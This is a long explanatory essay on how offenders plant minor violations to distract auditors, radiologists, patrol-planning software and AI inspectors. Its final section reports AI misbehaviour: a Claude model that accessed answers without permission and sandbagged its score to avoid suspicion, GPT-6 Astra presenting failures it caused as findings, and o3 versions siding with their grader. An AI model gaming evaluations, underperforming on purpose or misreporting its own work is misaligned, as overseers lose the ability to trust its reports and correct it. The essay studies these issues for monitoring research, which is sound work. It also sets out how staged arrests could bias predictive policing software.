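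Luippold also points out that the higher score might come from using both tactics at once rather than from the warning leading auditors to the errors. He proposes distinguishing between these explanations by warning auditors about one area and planting the errors in another.

### How the clean accounts helped the company

The finance magazine CFO reported that 7% of the auditors sent to clean accounts found the misstatement, compared with 44% of those sent to accounts with easy errors. Those percentages come from an analysis in which Luippold excluded everyone who listed five or more false suspicions, so that nobody got credit for naming accounts indiscriminately. The exclusion removed four of the five auditors who had found the misstatement after a warning about clean accounts. With everyone included, the figures are 24% and 47%, and the gap is no longer statistically significant.

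The clean accounts therefore did less to stop auditors from noticing the misstatement than the 7% suggests. Their clearest effect was to add false suspicions to the lists of auditors who did notice it. Those five auditors listed about seven problems each, while the six who found it when neither tactic was used listed three or four. An audit team with time to follow up seven suspicions would still catch Flexpack, but a team with time for two might well not. Even on Luippold's score, the difference between sending auditors to clean accounts and doing nothing could be chance (0.04 against 0.19, p = 0.12).

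Luippold thinks that auditors who found nothing wrong in the supposedly risky area may have relaxed about the rest. This does not fit very well with the time they spent, which averaged 62 minutes, compared with 35 for auditors who received neither tactic. They also looked at slightly more pages. Relaxed auditors would probably have finished sooner and listed fewer suspicions. These auditors may instead have expected to find a problem, failed to find it where they were looking, and started to suspect accounts that were fine. But the times varied enormously, and the auditors worked unsupervised on their own computers, so a few long interruptions could have raised the average.

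### Trust in management

After the review, the auditors rated how far they agreed with several statements about managers and audits. Three-quarters said they would find management more credible if it pointed out risky areas to them. Only a quarter agreed that managers try to distract auditors with easy errors, although some of the auditors had just received accounts containing easy errors meant to distract them. Nearly nine in ten thought auditors usually investigate further after finding easy errors.

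Auditors who were more sceptical of managers scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.07 for the less sceptical. Luippold takes this as a reason for audit firms to give more training in scepticism. But he asked the questions measuring scepticism after the review, and an auditor who had just caught management hiding $450,000 of pay had a good reason to give sceptical answers. Asking them beforehand would have been a better test.

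Luippold mentioned some evidence that managers use such tactics. A former manager at a technology company told him that when auditors found corrections that would reduce profit, he steered them towards others that would increase it. This is only one man's account, and the corrections he steered them towards were worth money to the company, so they were not quite token violations.

### The published version and a follow-up in Iran

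*Managing audits to manage earnings* (Luippold, Kida and colleagues, 2015), the journal version of the dissertation, was published six years later and reaches the same main conclusion. Auditors did worst when management diverted them to clean accounts and best when it diverted them to accounts with other errors. The paper calls these tactics "diversions" rather than "baiting", the dissertation's term, and concludes that managers could exploit a tactic as simple as pointing auditors to a clean area.

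Easy errors have not made auditors more alert in every study. Safipour Afshar, Pourheidari and colleagues (2019), in *Audit management, need for closure and detection of misstatements*, gave accounts with a diverting statement and several errors to 79 auditors in Iran. They found that directing auditors to accounts with errors did not improve detection, though the paper's comments on practical implications state the opposite. If the reported result is right, the effect is either weak or depends on the auditors and the accounts.

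### When finding one target hides another

Research on medical images gives more reason to worry about easy finds. Radiologists have known since the 1960s that a reader who spots one abnormality in an X-ray is more likely to miss another. They call this "satisfaction of search" because they first thought the reader felt satisfied and stopped looking.

In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect by hiding faint faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each picture contained zero, one or two faces. Easy faces stood out, while hard ones blended into the leaves. Participants clicked on every face they found. Some participants saw a picture with the easy face and others saw the same picture without it, so the hard face was identical in both versions.

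| Participants | Found the hard face when it was alone | Found it when an easy face was also there |
|---|---|---|
| 60 members of the public | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

Participants also stopped searching sooner after finding the easy face. When members of the public missed the hard face, they had searched for an average of 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy one, but 16.5 seconds if the hard face was the only one there. People who kept searching longer after finding the easy face tended to lose less accuracy. The radiologists' results are less certain because the researchers could recruit only 18 of the roughly 40 participants they had calculated they needed.

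*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), a review of earlier research, reports that stopping early only partly explains why people miss a second item after finding a first. In one early study, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, but missed more abnormalities. In another, they had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Finding the first abnormality may use up attention or memory that the radiologist needs to find the second. It may also lead the radiologist to look for similar ones. In a simulated baggage check, people missed fewer second items when the two items were alike.

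This could matter for token violations. If an inspector who finds a missing form then looks for other missing forms, a company hiding a leaking pipe would do better to plant paperwork errors than a smaller leak. Luippold's experiment couldn't test this, because his easy errors were all of similar kinds and none was in staff pay.

Researchers have also had to revise their estimates of the effect, because in many laboratory studies they counted only the trials in which people found the easy target first. This excluded trials in which the hard target happened to be easy to see, and so made people look worse at finding it. Adamo and colleagues report that correcting the calculation for one dataset reduced a standard measure of the effect from 1.63 to 0.95, which is still large. Hollingworth and colleagues applied a similar correction and still found the effect.

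Newer studies of chest X-rays have not fully reproduced the older findings. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues write in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* that an extra abnormality made radiologists less accurate at telling normal images from abnormal ones in studies that used film, but more reluctant to report anything in recent studies. Either way they can miss a real abnormality, but reluctant radiologists also raise fewer false alarms.

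Berbaum and Caldwell, in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, tested software that marked lung tumours for radiologists. Even prompts that always pointed to a real tumour did not counteract the satisfaction-of-search effect on other abnormalities. The researchers suspected that radiologists with prompts searched less for anything the software had not marked.

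### Why a found error can have opposite effects

An easy error is evidence about the company as well as about one account. Suppose 20% of companies keep careless or dishonest books, and 40% of these have a serious hidden misstatement, compared with 5% of other companies. Suppose also that an auditor who checks one area would find easy errors at 80% of the careless or dishonest companies and 10% of the others.

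| What the auditor knows | Chance of a serious misstatement |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12% |
| The area contains easy errors | 28% |
| The area is clean | 7% |

With these invented figures, a sensible auditor looks harder after finding easy errors and relaxes a little after finding none. This fits the scores of the auditors who read the warning, and some EPA staff treated companies that disclosed violations the same way. A client can exploit this reasoning by choosing which area the auditor checks. If dishonest companies can always steer auditors to clean accounts, the auditor learns almost nothing from finding those accounts clean, and the estimate should stay near 12%. Auditors can avoid this by choosing at least some of the areas themselves, preferably at random.

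A study in Adamo and colleagues' review found that people in the laboratory also search for longer when they expect a second target. A radiologist may have less reason than an auditor to expect one, since a broken rib is little evidence of whether the patient also has a tumour. Radiologists also work under time pressure, and the participants who searched for faces had to average no more than 30 seconds a picture. Luippold's auditors had no deadline, so pursuing a new suspicion took only some extra time.

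His auditors also had no target like the narcotics officers' four arrests a month, so the experiment could not show whether easy errors make people stop once they have found enough. They saw Flexpack only once, so they had no working relationship to protect and no chance to learn its habits.

To help fill this gap, researchers could repeat Luippold's experiment, giving every auditor an hour and telling half of them that their supervisor expects two errors. If easy errors reduced detection only among the auditors given this target, there would be good reason to blame the target rather than the auditors' attention. The test would need far more than 19 people in each group, or AI reviewers instead.

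## Patrol planning systems that learn from the offenders they watch

Luippold's auditors saw Flexpack's accounts only once, so nothing they found could affect a later audit. Software that plans patrols uses recorded violations to decide where to send guards or officers next. An offender who knows this may choose his violations partly to influence future patrols. Game theorists have worked out how much he can gain this way. Research on predictive policing shows that such software can go wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

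### Random patrols against an attacker who watches

A security game is a mathematical model of an enforcer with fewer guards than places to protect. The enforcer, called the defender, commits to a random schedule, such as guarding one airport terminal on 60% of days and another on 40%. The attacker can learn these percentages by watching long enough, but he can't tell where the guard will be on a particular day. He then strikes wherever he expects to gain most. Games like this, in which one player commits first and the other responds, are called Stackelberg games.

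The best-known system built on this model is ARMOR, which scheduled patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) described such systems as in use at the airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) cites ARMOR as one of the deployments that made the model standard, but doesn't say whether the airport still uses it.

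A defender can work out her best schedule only if she knows how much the attacker values each target. If she doesn't, she can try different schedules and see where he attacks. Gan and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. Neither side loses anything if an attack fails.

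If the guard is at A with probability c and at B the rest of the time, the attacker expects to gain 3(1 − c) from A and c from B. A is the better target until c reaches 3/4. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs could find this switching point by varying c and watching where he strikes. If he strikes A at 0.5 and 0.7 but B at 0.8, she knows the point lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and further trials would narrow the range around 3/4. She could then infer that he values A three times as much as B.

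It is also the defender's best schedule. With the guard at A three-quarters of the time, the attacker expects to gain 3/4 from striking either target. The model assumes that he breaks the tie in her favour by striking A, so she loses 1/4 on average.

### Pretending that both targets are worth the same

Now suppose the attacker behaves from the start as though A were worth only 1 to him. He switches to B as soon as the guard spends more than half the time at A, and the defender concludes that she should split the guard evenly.

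| | Honest attacker | Attacker who pretends |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Guard at B | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Defender's average loss | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Attacker's average gain | 3/4 | 3/2 |

The attacker gives up some of his payoff by pretending while the defender is still learning. If she tries c = 0.6, he could expect 1.2 from attacking A, but he attacks B for 0.6 to keep up the pretence. Once she settles on the even split, he gains an extra 0.75 from every attack, so one later attack more than makes up for the loss. Gan and colleagues leave losses during the learning period out of their model because they expect the defender to learn quickly and then repeat the schedule many times.

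The strike on B resembles a token violation because it is a real attack meant for the defender to see. But it works by misleading her about what the attacker wants, so it would work even if she had no enforcement target to meet.

Gan and colleagues prove that this example is typical. A defender can calculate her maximin strategy, the schedule that minimizes her worst possible loss, without observing the attacker at all. They show that the attacker always has a best deception that leads her to this same schedule. If the schedule gives every target some protection but none full protection, all his best deceptions lead her to it.

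The two-target game shows why. If the defender splits her guard time evenly, she expects to lose at most 1/2 whatever the attacker wants, so she will never choose a schedule from which she expects to lose more. The target he strikes must therefore be guarded at least half the time. The best he can do is strike A when it is guarded exactly half the time, and he achieves this by pretending to value the targets equally.

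More generally, the attacker can pretend that he gains whatever the defender loses. She has little reason to doubt this, because many real attackers want to cause as much damage as possible.

The average damage may be much smaller than the theorem suggests. When Gan and colleagues generated games at random, a defender who trusted the attacker lost very little. She lost far more when they made sure the attacker could imitate someone whose gains mirrored her losses, so the danger depends on whether the attacker has a useful identity to imitate. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also reports small average losses in random games, and gives one example in which the deception leaves both sides better off.

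### Committing in advance to a rule

The deception works because the attacker knows the defender will adopt whatever schedule looks best given what she has learned. She can instead commit to a rule that sets a schedule for each kind of attacker she might conclude she is facing, and tell the attacker the rule.

In the two-target game, the defender could respond to an attacker who seems to value the targets equally by guarding A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who really valued them equally would then strike B, for an expected gain of 0.51. One who is pretending must also strike B to keep up the pretense, and 0.51 is less than the 0.75 he could have had by being honest. Against an attacker who really values the targets equally, the defender loses only 0.01 by making this change.

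The defender can't take 1% off B's protection whatever she learns. Against an honest attacker who values A three times as much as B, she would guard A 75% of the time and B 24%. He would switch to B, and she would lose 0.76 instead of 0.25. She also has to allow for other false valuations, because an attacker who pretended that A was worth 1.02 could still gain almost 1.5 from each attack if the rule made no adjustment for that case.

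A good rule can involve very little loss. Gan, Xu and colleagues describe a ranger protecting two conservation areas from a poacher whose preferences depend on black-market prices. At some prices he values the areas equally, and at others he strongly prefers one but can gain by hiding that preference. If both situations are equally likely, a ranger who ignores the deception scores 0 on average. The best rule of this kind raises her average score to almost 0.25, and lowers her score by only 0.005 when the poacher values the areas equally.

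Finding the best rule is sometimes impractical. For security games with a limited list of attacker types, Gan, Guo and colleagues give an algorithm that stays fast as the numbers of targets and types grow. For Stackelberg games in general, Gan, Xu and colleagues show that even finding a reasonably good approximation is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. The problem becomes manageable if the defender can choose at random among several schedules for each type and accepts only rules under which the attacker does best by being honest.

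If the possible attacker types are unlimited or unknown, Gan, Guo and colleagues suggest making it harder to predict which of several equally good targets the attacker will have to strike. In their tests with an attacker who gained what the defender lost, this usually did better than trusting him but worse than the best rule.

All these rules assume that the attacker keeps pretending. At 50% and 49%, he must strike B to maintain the pretence, but he could abandon it and strike A for an expected gain of 1.5. Gan, Guo and colleagues exclude this because it would alert the defender. That is reasonable if she reacts after one attack, but an agency that revised its schedule once a year might lose 0.5 per attack until the next revision. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a deceiver who switches behaviour, although in that paper the player who moves first deceives the one who responds.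 The deceiver ensures that one option gives high rewards until the learner rates it highly, then changes behaviour so that it is no longer the learner's best choice.

The assumption about ties also matters. If the honest attacker chose between A and B with equal probability, the defender's schedule of 3/4 and 1/4 would lose 1/2 on average, no better than the even split. She could guard A 74% of the time so that he gains more from attacking A, but the difference would be small (0.78 against 0.74 for B), and an attacker who makes small mistakes would often choose B anyway. If she guards A 65% of the time, he has a clear reason to choose it (1.05 against 0.65), and she loses 0.35 when he does. Rahman and colleagues tested plans that allow for such mistakes in simulated computer networks protected by decoys. Depending on the scenario, the defender scored 46% to 175% better than with standard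 plans.

### Whether learning can still pay

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows that in most randomly generated Stackelberg games with many possible types of opponent, the player who commits first can gain by learning, even if the opponent plans ahead and can switch behaviour at any time. A condition that guarantees this held in 60% to 99% of the random games with five possible types, depending on how many actions each player had, and in 33% to 73% of those with two. The paper also shows that pricing, the subject of a well-known result about learning from a strategic opponent, is an unusual case. A shop that sells repeatedly to the same patient customer can't profit from learning what he is willing to pay, because he will refuse a price he could accept in order to get a lower one later.

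In their proof, the first player promises to wait until the last round to use what she has learned. An opponent who wants to mislead her must therefore accept losses in earlier rounds and can benefit only once.

In the two-target game, suppose the defender guards A 52% of the time and B 48% for nine days. On the tenth and last day, she switches to guarding A 75% of the time and B 25%, but only if the attacker has struck A every day. Neither an attacker who prefers A nor one who values both targets equally then has a reason to pretend to be the other. The one who prefers A would have to strike B at least once to prevent the switch, losing 0.92 that day and gaining only 0.69 on the last. The one who values both equally could bring about the switch by striking A for nine days, but he would lose 0.36 over those days and gain only 0.23 on the last.

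The benefit to the defender is small because she uses what she has learned on only one day in ten. Over the ten days, she loses 4.57 to the attacker who prefers A and 5.2 to the other, compared with 5 to either if she had split the guard evenly throughout. If the two attackers are equally likely, learning reduces her expected loss by about 2%.

Albert and colleagues also assume that the defender can make a binding promise and knows how likely each type is. A defender who plans for the worst case generally gains nothing from learning. The best rule is again NP-hard to compute, but in their simulations a simpler rule that learns for the first few rounds and then fixes the schedule performed almost as well.

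Another approach is to limit the defender's regret, the gap between her score and that of the best single schedule in hindsight. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method whose expected regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the limit on expected regret per round falls to a tenth. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses how many attackers appear, what types they are and how many targets each one strikes.

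A defender with low regret can still be deceived by an offender who pretends consistently. If he always acts as though A and B were worth the same, the even split is the best single schedule against him. She has no regret, yet she loses twice as much as she would if he were honest.

*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) limits how far the opponent can distort what the learner sees and calculates how much regret is unavoidable within that limit. In one example, the distortion helps the learner by partly correcting a bias in her estimates.

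### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. PredPol, a widely used American system later renamed Geolitica, borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raises the predicted risk nearby for a while, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. But police record more crime where they patrol, and those records go into the next forecast.

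In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times more drug arrests around two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, but estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm would have sent patrols to the areas with many arrests, subjecting black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

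Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The predicted gap between targeted and other areas kept growing. Because the 20% was not measured, the simulation shows how the loop works but not how strong it is in practice.

Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the feedback loop does not depend on the drug-use estimates, because even records that represented crime accurately at first would stop doing so once patrols followed them. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) adds that the problem is worse for offences that police discover themselves, for example through stop and search, than for those the public reports.

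### A model with coloured balls

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model the loop as an urn of coloured balls. One officer patrols two districts. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in the first district, and each black ball for one in the second. Every morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the district it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in.

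If both districts have the same crime rate, each one's share of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on luck. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the district with the 11% chance eventually gets all the patrols.

Sending every patrol to the second district would not be a failure for an enforcer judged by how many crimes it detects. It finds 11 crimes per 100 visits, compared with about 10.5 if patrols were in proportion to crime. Ensign and colleagues take proportional patrols as the goal, and by that standard the result is badly wrong, because the first district has almost as much crime but no longer has any patrols to record it.

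They also ran the model with figures from Oakland. The area with the most recorded drug crime started with 609 balls and the next with 379. Estimated drug use would add 3.69 and 2.82 a day if an officer were there, so the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols. The average path of the urn is easy to calculate, both when every record stays in it and when 1% of the balls disappear each day, as in their simulations:

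| Day | Patrols to the first area, all records kept | Patrols to the first area, 1% of records lost daily |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% |
| 100 | 63% | 64% |
| 365 | 66% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 94% |

Discarding old records to keep forecasts up to date speeds up the loop, because fewer remain to outweigh the new ones.

Crimes reported by the public weaken the loop because people can report them no matter where the police patrol. If reported crimes and crimes discovered by police count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area about 60% of the patrols in the long run, only three percentage points too many. This assumes that people everywhere report crime at the same rate. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, a model trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where reporting rates were lower.

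### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, with a larger share discarded where patrols are more frequent. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and police spend 90 days in the first and 10 in the second, finding one crime a day. The software gives each record from the first district a 10% chance of being kept and each record from the second a 90% chance. On average it keeps nine from each, so the districts correctly appear to have equal crime.

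In simulations, the corrected urn settled at the right share of patrols. The same correction brought PredPol's forecasts close to the right share on average, though they still varied a lot. An agency could use it without changing the forecasting software, but would need to know how likely each patrol was to go to each place. The correction assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is. If they search harder in one district, the extra discoveries still distort the forecast.

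Older methods also create feedback loops. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime. The study simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions. PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of them, and gave black and white neighbourhoods the most equal police presence in five. Both methods produced feedback, but PredPol's bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases the loop sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland.

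Evidence from real patrols is more reassuring but narrower. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports a randomised trial in which patrol areas were chosen by an algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others. According to Semsar and colleagues, the trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two methods. It did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated after long use, as the urn model predicts.

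### How a staged crime could enter the loop

None of these feedback studies examined offenders who stage crimes to influence the software, so the effect has to be inferred from the urn model. Suppose a gang works in one district and pays people to get caught with small amounts of drugs in another. Each arrest records a crime that happened, unlike an invented breath test, and the software treats it like any other crime.

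If the districts have equal crime rates and ten records each, the gang's district has an expected long-run share of half the patrols. If the gang stages ten arrests in the other district at the start, that share falls to a third, even if it never stages another. With 1,000 records in each district, the same ten arrests would make almost no difference. The gang would gain most when the software is new or keeps only recent records.

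If the gang's district has more crime, staging a few early arrests in the other district only delays the patrols, but a steady supply could keep them away. Suppose officers find a crime on 11% of visits to the gang's district and 10% of visits to the other. If the gang stages arrests on another two of every hundred visits to the other district, the rate there rises to 12%, and in the model that district eventually gets all the patrols. The gang has to pay for more arrests as patrols there increase, which may limit how long it can continue.

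Two studies make the first step plausible. *FairSense* (2025) describes how a short rise in crime or a single wrong prediction could start the loop. In an earlier simulation, summarised by Semsar and colleagues, Brantingham added crimes to real records to imitate officers who exaggerate what they see. Adding 10% noticeably changed the model's estimates. Neither study involved offenders who chose where the extra crimes would appear.

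The correction for patrol frequency could make staged arrests more effective. If 90% of patrols go to the gang's district, the software keeps 90% of the records from the other district and only 10% from the gang's. An arrest staged in the quiet district then counts nine times as much as a real one where the gang works. The correction removes the effect of where the police went, but not the effect of staging. More generally, a filter trained on correctly labelled examples can still go wrong if those examples don't represent the cases it is later used on.

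An agency could limit the damage by sending some patrols to randomly chosen districts, much as some tax authorities choose some audits at random, and estimating crime rates from those patrols alone. The gang could still stage arrests for these patrols, but it could not stop them from visiting the district where it works.

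## Language models as inspectors

Patrol-planning software decides where officers go, but people still do the searching. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do the searching itself because it can read code, accounts, messages or logs of another program's actions. If someone plants a minor violation for it to find, the model may report it and stop, or it may keep looking.

### What the models inspect

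The best-documented use is monitoring other AI systems. Companies increasingly run AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls it typical to have one leading AI agent monitor another in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that the monitor may read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, with the aim of blocking an action before it does harm. The number of alarms is a poor measure of how often the monitor succeeds in doing this. When AISI counted how often models cheated in its own tests, it treated the monitor's count as a lower limit.

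Software companies might also use language models to sort warnings about possible bugs. Their existing tools scan code without running it and raise many false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested language models as a filter for these warnings in an industrial setting and concluded that they could replace at least one round of manual review. But their recall, the share of what they should find that they do find, was below the 90% that companies expect. A company that judged such a filter only by how many warnings it dismissed would reward it for dismissing warnings about real bugs.

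Content moderation is a third use, although the AI systems behind Meta's removal counts and prevalence estimates need not all be language models.

As of December 2026, there is no known public case of anyone deliberately feeding token violations to a language model. This is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because each token violation the model reported would count as a correct detection and improve its record, and few outsiders can see what a model is inspecting.

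In the closest incident, the AI system was the one being monitored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case, documented by Anthropic, in which one of the company's Claude models gained access to a task's answers without permission. The model then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Rodchenkov had a similar worry when his laboratory went too long without reporting a positive. But the model gave up part of its score rather than offering a smaller violation in place of a larger one.

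### Code with several flaws

Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, tested how well language models find several security flaws in one file. They had a language model rewrite real code from GitHub to include one, three, five or nine kinds of flaw from a standard list of 25. They then told five models to identify all the flaws in each file and reply with only a list.

The miss rate rose steeply with the number of flaws. These are the results for three of the models on files in the programming language C:

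| Flaws planted in each file | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed 6% | missed 10% | missed 30% |
| 3 | missed 38% | missed 47% | missed 76% |
| 5 | missed 46% | missed 60% | missed 79% |
| 9 | missed 54% | missed 70% | missed 85% |

The pattern was less regular in other languages. In Python, Llama missed 49% of flaws when there was one, 60% when there were three and 41% when there were nine. The models generally did worse with three flaws than with one, but they did not always get worse as more were added.

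Pushkar and colleagues describe the models as in effect "giving up" after finding a few flaws, but this description fits some models better than others. Among the C files, Llama found an average of 2.7 flaws in files with five flaws and 4.2 in files with nine, so it did not stop at a fixed number. Qwen2.5-32B found 0.7 in files with three and only 1.3 in files with nine, which looks more like giving up. The models returned only lists, though, so nobody could see how they had searched.

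Other explanations are possible. A file with nine kinds of flaw may include some that are harder to spot than the one kind in a single-flaw file. The model that planted the flaws may also have failed to insert all nine, in which case the test would count the absent flaws as misses.

The models may also have detected more flaws than they reported. In the C files, almost every flaw they reported was one that Pushkar and colleagues had planted, which is surprising because code from real projects may contain other flaws. Perhaps the models listed only flaws they detected with high confidence, or perhaps the scoring was too lenient on wrong answers. If the first explanation is right, asking the models to rate their confidence for each of the 25 kinds of flaw might recover some of the missing ones.

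The misses were also concentrated in certain files. If Llama had missed each flaw independently with a 54% chance, it would have given a complete list for about one nine-flaw file in a thousand, but it did so for 5% of them. An average miss rate can therefore combine files that the model reads well with files that it reads very badly. A supervisor would want to know what the badly read files have in common, because a subject with something to hide might prefer their file to be among them.

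All five models are old by late-2026 standards, so their miss rates are a poor guide to what current models would miss. The experiment is more useful as a design that researchers could repeat.

*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) found a similar decline when models had to identify faulty lines of code. Most did markedly worse when a file had two or three faulty lines. But a single fault can span several lines, so this does not show that finding one fault makes a model overlook another.

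A model can also reject a faulty file for the wrong reason. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined cases in which models had correctly rejected short programs with bugs. On three sets of problems, GPT-4o correctly described the symptom, such as a wrong output, in 95% to 100% of these cases, but identified the right type of bug in only 58% to 71%. A supervisor who counted rejected files would give it full credit for all of them, even though the programmer might fix the wrong thing.

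None of these experiments planted an easy flaw to distract the model from a serious one. Pushkar and colleagues came closest, but they varied the number of flaws in each file and did not compare easy flaws with serious ones. Researchers could test this directly by following the design of the experiment with hidden faces. They could put the same serious flaw in two copies of a file, add an obvious minor flaw to one copy, and compare how often the model misses the serious flaw in each.

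### Picking out what matters

The code experiments also show little about whether models can tell serious findings from trivial ones. Pushkar and colleagues gave every flaw the same weight, so a model could score well while missing the one that would let an attacker in.

The research group Epoch AI has more relevant evidence, although it comes from research tasks, not inspections. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

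*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round of tests. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own poor setup had caused them.

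An inspector with the same habits might submit a report after one reading, listing a missing signature at the top and a suspicious payment on page nine. It might also report a problem it had caused, for example by recording an attachment as missing after failing to open it. Both reports would add to the detection count. Epoch's tasks contained no planted distractions, so they don't measure how easily someone being monitored could exploit these habits.

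A supervisor could at least detect poor judgement by asking the model to rank its findings from most to least serious, then comparing that ranking with one by an experienced human inspector who had read the same documents.

### Training on the number of findings

A model may develop a preference for trivial findings during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher scores more likely.

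Suppose a model inspects the same set of accounts twice, and a grader awards one point for each correct finding. In the first attempt, the model quickly lists six formatting errors and scores 6. In the second, it spends all its effort tracing a hidden payment and scores 1. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average, here 3.5. The first attempt is 2.5 points above average and the second is 2.5 below, so training makes the model less likely to do the work the supervisor most wanted. The count does harm only when serious searches use up effort that could go into easy ones, because a model with enough time for both would score 7.

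Penalties for false alarms can cause a separate problem, because they affect what a model reports after it has finished searching. Suppose a correct finding earns 1 point, a false alarm costs *c* points, and the model thinks a suspicion has probability *p* of being right. Reporting it improves the expected score when

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c).

If the model loses one point for a false alarm, it should report only violations it rates as more than 50% likely. It will report a missing signature, which is almost certain, but not a payment it rates as 30% likely to be fraudulent, even though most supervisors would want to hear about that payment.

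Awarding *w* points for a serious finding lowers the threshold to c/(w + c), which is about 9% for a weight of ten. That weight was far too low to make the inspector with 100 hours search for serious violations, but it is enough to make a model report one it has already found signs of.

Neither effect requires the model to have any information about its grader. Højmark and colleagues study a further possibility they call reward-seeking, in which a model has some idea of what its grader rewards and acts on it, even when its users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like an obedient one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

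To test whether a model was siding with its grader or its users, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy followed the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was siding with the grader. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party on short programming tasks.

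They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more. A separate test made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish the task:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when documents described the grader as rewarding completion | Broke its promise when documents described it as rewarding honesty |
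|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version responded much more strongly to what it believed the grader wanted, in both directions. Training that rewarded cheating also strengthened this tendency. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This suggests that written instructions telling an AI inspector to look for serious violations may have little effect if the model predicts that its score depends on how many it finds. But Højmark and colleagues did not study inspectors. Their tasks involved coding, the o3 versions had no safety training, and they limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. Nobody in the experiments was trying to satisfy the model with easy findings. The study is good evidence that training can make a model adjust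 its behavior to suit its grader, but it is an inference that such a model would favor token violations.

Researchers could test that step with the same method. They would teach one copy of an inspector that its grader counts findings while its agency wants serious ones, and teach another copy the reverse. Both copies would then inspect the same files. If the first copy reported more trivial problems and missed more serious ones, its beliefs about the grader would be the likely cause.

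### Known-answer tests in airports and in software

Airports have long used known-answer tests on baggage screeners. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener decides whether to flag the bag, and the software then reveals that the threat was fictional. Real bombs are so rare that a screener could otherwise work for years without anyone learning whether he would notice one. People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the fictional ones may help keep screeners alert.

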